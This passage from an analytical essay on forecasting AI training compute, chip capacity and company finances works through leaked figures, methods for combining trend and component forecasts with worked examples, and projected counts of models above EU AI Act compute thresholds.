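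The loss is easier to misread. Zitron reports that OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, while TechSpot's headline gives $21 billion. The smaller figure matches spending minus revenue. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of $34 billion in spending and $13 billion in revenue. The larger figure must include other charges, so averaging the two would give nearly $30 billion, which fits neither definition of the loss. OpenAI's filing was still confidential when these reports appeared, so they are leaks of audited figures, not public accounts.

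### Rumours about models

Technical rumours are harder to check. In 2021 Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. He said this came from talking to OpenAI. Sam Altman dismissed the figure in early 2023, and later estimates are far lower. Feldman was a named and reasonably well-placed source, but his company was promoting hardware for models of roughly that size.

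A component estimate would have shown that the rumour was doubtful. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word in the training text. A 100-trillion-parameter model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would need

6 × 10¹⁴ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Under Vladimir Nesov's assumptions about utilization and training time, that would take roughly 160,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The calculation doesn't completely rule out the rumour, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

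The estimate of GPT-4's training compute that most people now use, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes largely from a leak that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in July 2023. According to the leak, GPT-4 used 280 billion of its 1.8 trillion parameters for each token and trained on 13 trillion tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leak also described about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilization, and the midpoints of those ranges give the same total.

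This agreement shows that the leaked numbers are consistent, but whoever compiled them may have calculated one from another. OpenAI has never confirmed them, so their accuracy is still unknown. That uncertainty also affects estimates of how fast training compute has grown. If GPT-6 used about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, OpenAI's training compute grew threefold a year after GPT-4. If the leaked figure were wrong by a factor of two, the growth rate would be 2.4-fold or 3.6-fold a year instead. The figure for GPT-5's training compute is also an outside estimate.

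People arguing over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, often compared figures that measured different things. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, and would cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. It said the cost excluded earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis then estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation and had spent far more on hardware.

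Both claims could be true. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in the reported time, the H800s would have to run at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is plausible. The calculation supports the reported cost of the final run, but it doesn't show how many other chips DeepSeek had, which is still disputed.

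These cases are not a random sample of leaks, because the leaks that anyone can check are mostly financial. Outsiders can check revenue and spending when a company sells shares, but no regulator requires it to publish a model's size or the number of chips in a training run. Most of the financial leaks here also concern one company. Forgotten rumours are missing too, and people may remember the 100-trillion figure only because it was so far off. The 8% error in Anthropic's reported costs is therefore a poor guide to the error in an anonymous claim about chips.

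### Several estimates, one source

Estimates that agree may all repeat one report, yet forecasters often gain confidence from the agreement. On 29 September 2026, for example, both Dina and PYMNTS put Anthropic's computing commitments at $518 billion. Dina took the figure from Reuters, and the prospectus was not yet public, so the two articles almost certainly count as one source.

Suppose *n* sources each have errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their sum is *nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

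*σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*

Averaging four independent sources reduces the variance of the error to 25% of one source's. If the correlation between the sources' errors, *ρ*, is 0.8, the variance falls only to (1 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 85%. If one source is typically wrong by a factor of 2, averaging the logarithms of four such correlated estimates reduces the typical error only to a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.4 for four independent sources.

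Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below *ρσ*². With ten sources, it is still 82% of the variance of a single source. Adding one equally good but independent source to the first four lowers it to 46%, if the forecaster gives the new source nearly half the weight. Checking a chip count against a building's power supply is therefore more useful than finding another article about the same leak.

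Research on data centres' electricity use shows how often estimates can share sources. In *Sources of data center energy estimates*, Mytton and Ashtine examined 258 estimates in 46 publications from 2007 to 2021. They recorded 676 links, each connecting a publication to a source it used for one part of its calculation, such as servers or storage.

Twenty of the 46 publications (43%) cited IDC, a market research firm, and 14 (30%) cited Cisco, which makes network equipment. Both firms' data are private, so most readers cannot check them. An error in IDC's figures could affect nearly half of the publications, and comparing the publications with each other might not reveal it.

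Many of the other sources were hard to examine too. Only 31% were peer-reviewed. Broken web links made 11% unavailable, and the publications described another 10% too vaguely for anyone to find them. About 17% had no publication year.

Mytton and Ashtine also conclude that most of the publications relied on old data, because 65% of the sources with a date were from 2015 or earlier. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the publications were also from 2015 or earlier and could not have cited anything newer.

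The audit probably understates how much the estimates have in common. Mytton and Ashtine checked only the sources each publication cited directly, not where those sources got their data. Two publications that cite different reports would look independent in the audit even if both reports used the same IDC figures.

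## How should a forecaster combine the two methods?

A forecaster who has both a trend extrapolation and a bottom-up estimate can average them or use each to look for mistakes in the other. Decades of research, mostly on sales and economic data, support averaging. Formal evidence for cross-checking is more limited, but it makes better use of what people know about chips and power stations.

### Simple models and averages

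In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 97 comparisons from 32 papers. None of the papers favoured complex methods on balance. In the 25 papers that measured the difference, complexity raised forecast errors by 27% on average.

Green and Armstrong's evidence for simple methods doesn't show that a trend will beat a component model. They call a method simple if the people using it can easily understand it, and a product of chips, speed and utilization could meet that definition. Their evidence counts more against a model with fifty inputs. It may also be biased, since Armstrong had argued for simple methods for decades.

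The M-competitions, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run since 1982, are a more neutral test. Entrants forecast the next values of many real series, mostly from business and economics. The fourth competition used 100,000 series, and Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) give the results in *The M4 Competition*:

| Method | Assumption | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Holt's method | The latest trend continues | 13.8% |
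| Simple exponential smoothing | No trend | 13.1% |
| Damped trend | The trend gradually fades | 12.7% |
| Average of these three | | 12.6% |
| Winning entry | Smoothing combined with a neural network | 11.4% |

The simple average slightly beat the best of the three methods it combined and clearly beat the worst. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations, while all six pure machine-learning entries did worse than the simple average. The two best entries were also well calibrated, with 95% ranges that contained about 95% of outcomes.

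Machine learning did much better in the fifth competition, where entrants forecast Walmart's sales. The winner's error was about 22% lower than the best standard method's. But those entrants could learn from 42,840 related series, whereas someone forecasting AI chip sales has one short series.

The competitions also provide little evidence about component models. In M4, entrants mostly had only past values and could not look up a company's orders or construction plans. They forecast at most six years ahead, and few of the series grew nearly as fast as AI computing power.

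In *Combining Forecasts*, Armstrong (2001) reviewed 30 comparisons and found that equal-weight averages had errors about 12.5% smaller than the typical forecast's in each average, though not necessarily smaller than the best one's. The reductions ranged from 3% to 24%. An average's absolute error can't exceed the mean absolute error of the forecasts in it, so only the size of the reduction is informative.

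Averaging forecasts doesn't reduce the typical error when they all miss in the same direction. AI 2027's component forecast and the trend both predicted too little growth in the world's stock of AI chips for 2025, so the error of their average was exactly the mean of their two errors. If one had been too high and the other too low, the errors would have partly cancelled.

Weights that are optimal in theory often do worse in practice than equal weights. *A simple explanation of the forecast combination puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes this to errors in estimating the weights. Too few AI forecasts have resolved for anyone to estimate weights well, so a forecaster needs a good reason to move far from equal weights.

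### A procedure for combining them

The forecaster should first write down the target and the date, specifying, for example, whether "capacity" means chips sold or chips running. The trend forecast comes next, and it is better to fix its data and start date before seeing the component forecast, because someone who has seen that result can easily choose a start date that makes the trend agree with it. Ideally, a different person then builds the component forecast without seeing the trend.

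If the two methods disagree, the forecaster should find the component responsible. Suppose the trend gives 3.3-fold growth a year, made up of 2.2-fold growth in the number of chips and 1.5-fold growth in speed per chip. The component forecast gives 2-fold growth, with the same growth in speed but only 1.33-fold growth in the number of chips. The forecaster then has to explain why growth in chip production would slow from 2.2-fold to 1.33-fold. A packaging shortage might be a good reason. If nobody can name a good reason, the component estimate is probably too low.

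The check can also correct the trend. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI researchers projected investment in the largest training runs and then calculated how much power all those runs would need. The total for 2030 was unreasonably high in two of their three scenarios, so they lowered the investment figures. They also asked 13 colleagues to forecast two inputs, and the final scenarios roughly matched the average answers. This is weaker support because the colleagues worked at the same organization and probably knew the same data.

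A forecaster should record the source of each input and give it a realistic error factor, since an audited filing deserves a narrower range than an anonymous leak. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* provides a useful example, labeling estimates "confident" if they should be accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30.

The last steps are to publish the forecast, score it and revise it. The forecaster should publish the trend and component forecasts, each with a range, alongside the blend, because otherwise it would be impossible to tell later which method had done better. Sarma and colleagues recommend systematically comparing influential models' predictions with outcomes and deciding in advance what would trigger a reassessment. They argue that yearly reviews would be too slow if AI advances quickly.

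For chip sales, a trigger might be two consecutive quarters outside the 90% range. Requiring a second quarter guards against overreacting to one noisy figure. Ajeya Cotra may have overreacted this way in March 2026, when she abandoned her January forecast of AI time horizons after one very uncertain measurement.

### A worked example

Suppose the forecaster has made these checks and still has two different estimates of next year's growth. The component model gives 2-fold growth with a typical error factor of 1.4, and the trend gives 3.3-fold with a factor of 1.6. Averaging works best in logarithms:

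| | Component model | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2.0x | 3.3x |
| Logarithm of growth | 0.693 | 1.194 |
| Standard deviation (logarithm of the error factor) | 0.336 | 0.470 |
| Variance | 0.113 | 0.221 |
| Precision (1 ÷ variance) | 8.83 | 4.53 |
| Weight (share of total precision) | 66% | 34% |

The weighted average is 0.66 × 0.693 + 0.34 × 1.194 = 0.863, and e^0.863 is about 2.4-fold growth. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is 1 divided by the total precision, or 0.075. Its square root is 0.274, which corresponds to an error factor of 1.31. Combining the methods therefore gives a more precise forecast than either alone.

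If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same weights still give 2.4-fold growth, but the variance gains a covariance term:

0.075 + 2 × 0.66 × 0.34 × 0.5 × 0.336 × 0.470 ≈ 0.110

The error factor is now 1.39, hardly better than the component model's 1.4. The 90% range for growth widens from 1.5–3.7 to 1.4–4.1.

The correlated case is more realistic for AI. Component forecasters usually extrapolate growth in speed per chip, often from the same Epoch AI data that others use to fit the overall trend. Both methods also tend to miss a sudden change in spending. Above a correlation of about 0.72, the trend would no longer add useful information, and its best weight would be zero or negative.

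The ideal weights for a correlation of 0.5 (81% and 19%) would lower the forecast to 2.2-fold and barely change the error factor. Equal weights would give a forecast of 2.6-fold, with an error factor of 1.42. The choice of weights therefore matters less than the uncertainty that remains under any of them.

The same figures show whether the two forecasts are too far apart to average. The gap between them is 0.50 in logarithms. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.42, so this gap is unremarkable. If the gap were more than twice the standard deviation, meaning that one forecast was more than about 2.3 times the other, it would suggest that one method has a mistake or too narrow a range, and averaging would hide the problem.

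### A published combination: counting large models

The European Union's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing possible "systemic risks", so regulators need to know how many such models to expect. A 2025 forecast estimated this by combining the two methods. For annual growth in training compute, it gave 75% weight to a component-based estimate of 3.4-fold and 25% to a historical rate of 6.3-fold.

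A forecaster can use weights like these to average the two growth rates or to assign a probability to each. A weighted average in logarithms gives growth of 4.0-fold a year, or about 250-fold over four years. A probability mixture gives a 75% chance of roughly 130-fold growth over the same period and a 25% chance of roughly 1,600-fold. The average makes sense if both rates are imperfect estimates of one underlying rate. If supply limits will either slow growth or fail to, the result is unlikely to be in the middle, so the mixture makes more sense.

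A mixture also gives a wider range. In the worked example, treating the 66% and 34% weights as probabilities would raise the typical error factor from 1.31 to 1.57.

The model-count forecast has a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148.

To see whether it is on track, we need a path from the start of the forecast to 2028. Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, and going by their release dates, about 21 came out before 2025. The path from 21 to 165 depends on the shape of the growth:

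| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same percentage growth each year | 35 | 59 |
| Same number added each year | 57 | 93 |
| Epoch AI's count plus two a month | 45 | 69 |

The last row is an estimate of the outcome, based on the pace of new models in the first half of 2025. It falls between the two paths in both years, so the forecast looks reasonable so far. The true count for 2026 may well be higher. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

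The count is also uncertain. Epoch AI could not rule out 22 models beyond the 33 counted, which would bring the mid-2025 total to 55. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate of training compute, and 12 of the others are within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold. That factor was the average error when Epoch AI tested its method of estimating training compute from benchmark scores. Grading forecasts against such a count can therefore detect large errors but not small ones.

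Epoch AI has also projected the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, using six inputs that include investment, chip prices and the number of models developers release each year. The projection assumes that training compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030. Its median is about 10 models by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios for 2027 ranging from 10 to 80. The median rises to 235 in 2030, passing about 118 at the start of 2029. The combined forecast for almost the same date is 81, which is lower by a factor of 1.5.

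The projection for the start of 2026 was probably too high, at least for models whose training compute outsiders can estimate. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has only two models above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and Grok 4 became the third in July. For the projection to be right, seven more would have had to appear by the end of the year. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, but Vladimir Nesov's estimate is about five times as high, which would put it above the threshold. Secrecy may also have hidden other models above the threshold.

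It is too early to tell whether 75% was a good weight for the component-based rate. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth since 2020 suggests that the historical rate should have had more than 25% of the weight. But if GPT-6 Astra used about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known run has grown only 1.8-fold in the 14 months since Grok 4, which supports the slower, component-based rate. Equal weights would have given 4.6-fold growth, the same as Epoch AI's projection.

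### When to depart from the trend

Any exponential trend in chips or electricity must end eventually, but that fact alone doesn't help with a forecast for 2028. A forecaster needs a limit that they can measure and date. If a quantity grows *g*-fold a year, it reaches its limit after

ln(limit ÷ current value) ÷ ln *g*

years. The nine-month limit on training runs, expected around 2027, meets this standard. The forecaster should still ask how developers might respond. Epoch AI suggests that they could build clusters faster or spread a run across several.

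Josh You's argument about very large models is another good example. OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and he told Transformer that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Making models 100 times bigger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he called unrealistic, while doing so every three years would require about fivefold annual growth. He therefore expected no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. The forecast gives a size and a date, so people can check it, although estimates for GPT-6 are too uncertain to show whether the forecast has already failed.

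Contracts can also limit how far a trend can be extrapolated. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold annually. At that pace, the company would use up its reported commitments of $540 billion to $800 billion around the end of 2028. Continuing the trend after that would require new deals. The trend could break sooner if the existing contracts spread their payments over more years.

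Some departures from a trend are temporary. In an update reposted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI forecasts that no data centre will have meaningfully more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects capacity to return to the trend in late 2027 or early 2028, as specific new sites open. The record for a single site had been doubling every seven months, so after a year without a new record, the trend line would be 3.3 times too high. A forecaster should not use the trend for mid-2027 but could sensibly use it again for early 2028.

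Forecasts based on a general feeling that growth has gone on too long have a worse record. Energy experts were too cautious about solar and wind costs, as Todd was about AI capabilities. The trend in training compute that OpenAI described in 2018 ended, but the strongest warning came from a cost calculation.

Even a specific argument can be wrong about timing. It was sensible to predict that limits on reinforcement learning would slow the growth of AI time horizons, but outsiders could not measure how close those limits were, and growth had not slowed by November 2026.

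The M4 results offer some support for assuming a gradual slowdown by default, since the damped trend beat Holt's method on ordinary business series. But that assumption would have hurt forecasts of AI time horizons, where growth sped up. A forecaster who can't say when a limit will slow growth could keep the trend as the central estimate and widen the lower end of the range. The upper end should also allow for new techniques that make growth faster.

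### How far ahead to forecast

Kamiya and Coroamă advise against projecting data centres' electricity use more than five years ahead. They found that studies projecting more than ten years ahead were generally of lower quality, because most relied on proxy extrapolation. For longer periods, they recommend several scenarios built from components rather than a single growth rate. They also suggest checking projections against costs, available grid capacity and public acceptance. Andrae and Edler, for example, did not address who would build the power plants their highest forecast required.

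Five years is a rule of thumb that was not derived from measured forecast errors. Some decisions can't follow it, such as whether to build a power station that may run for decades. Planners can still use long-term scenarios to test whether an investment would survive different futures, without treating any scenario as a prediction.

The limit should probably be shorter for AI chips. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that the electricity use of the world's data centres has grown 8% to 13% a year since 2018, which compounds to 1.5-fold to 1.8-fold over five years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so it grows by that much in five to eight months.

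In the worked example, a forecast can quickly lose its value. With correlated errors, the combined growth rate has an error factor of 1.39 after one year. If the growth rate is wrong by the same factor every year, the forecast is off by a factor of 2.7 after three years and 5.3 after five. At five years, the 90% range extends a factor of 15 above and below the central estimate. If each year's error is independent, the typical five-year error is only a factor of 2.1. Most real forecasts probably fall between these two cases.

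The best weights also depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. Component forecasters have an advantage while they can count orders and buildings under construction, but beyond about two years they increasingly have to extrapolate a trend for each component. The forecaster should then give the overall trend more weight, unless one of the components will reach a measured limit before the target date.
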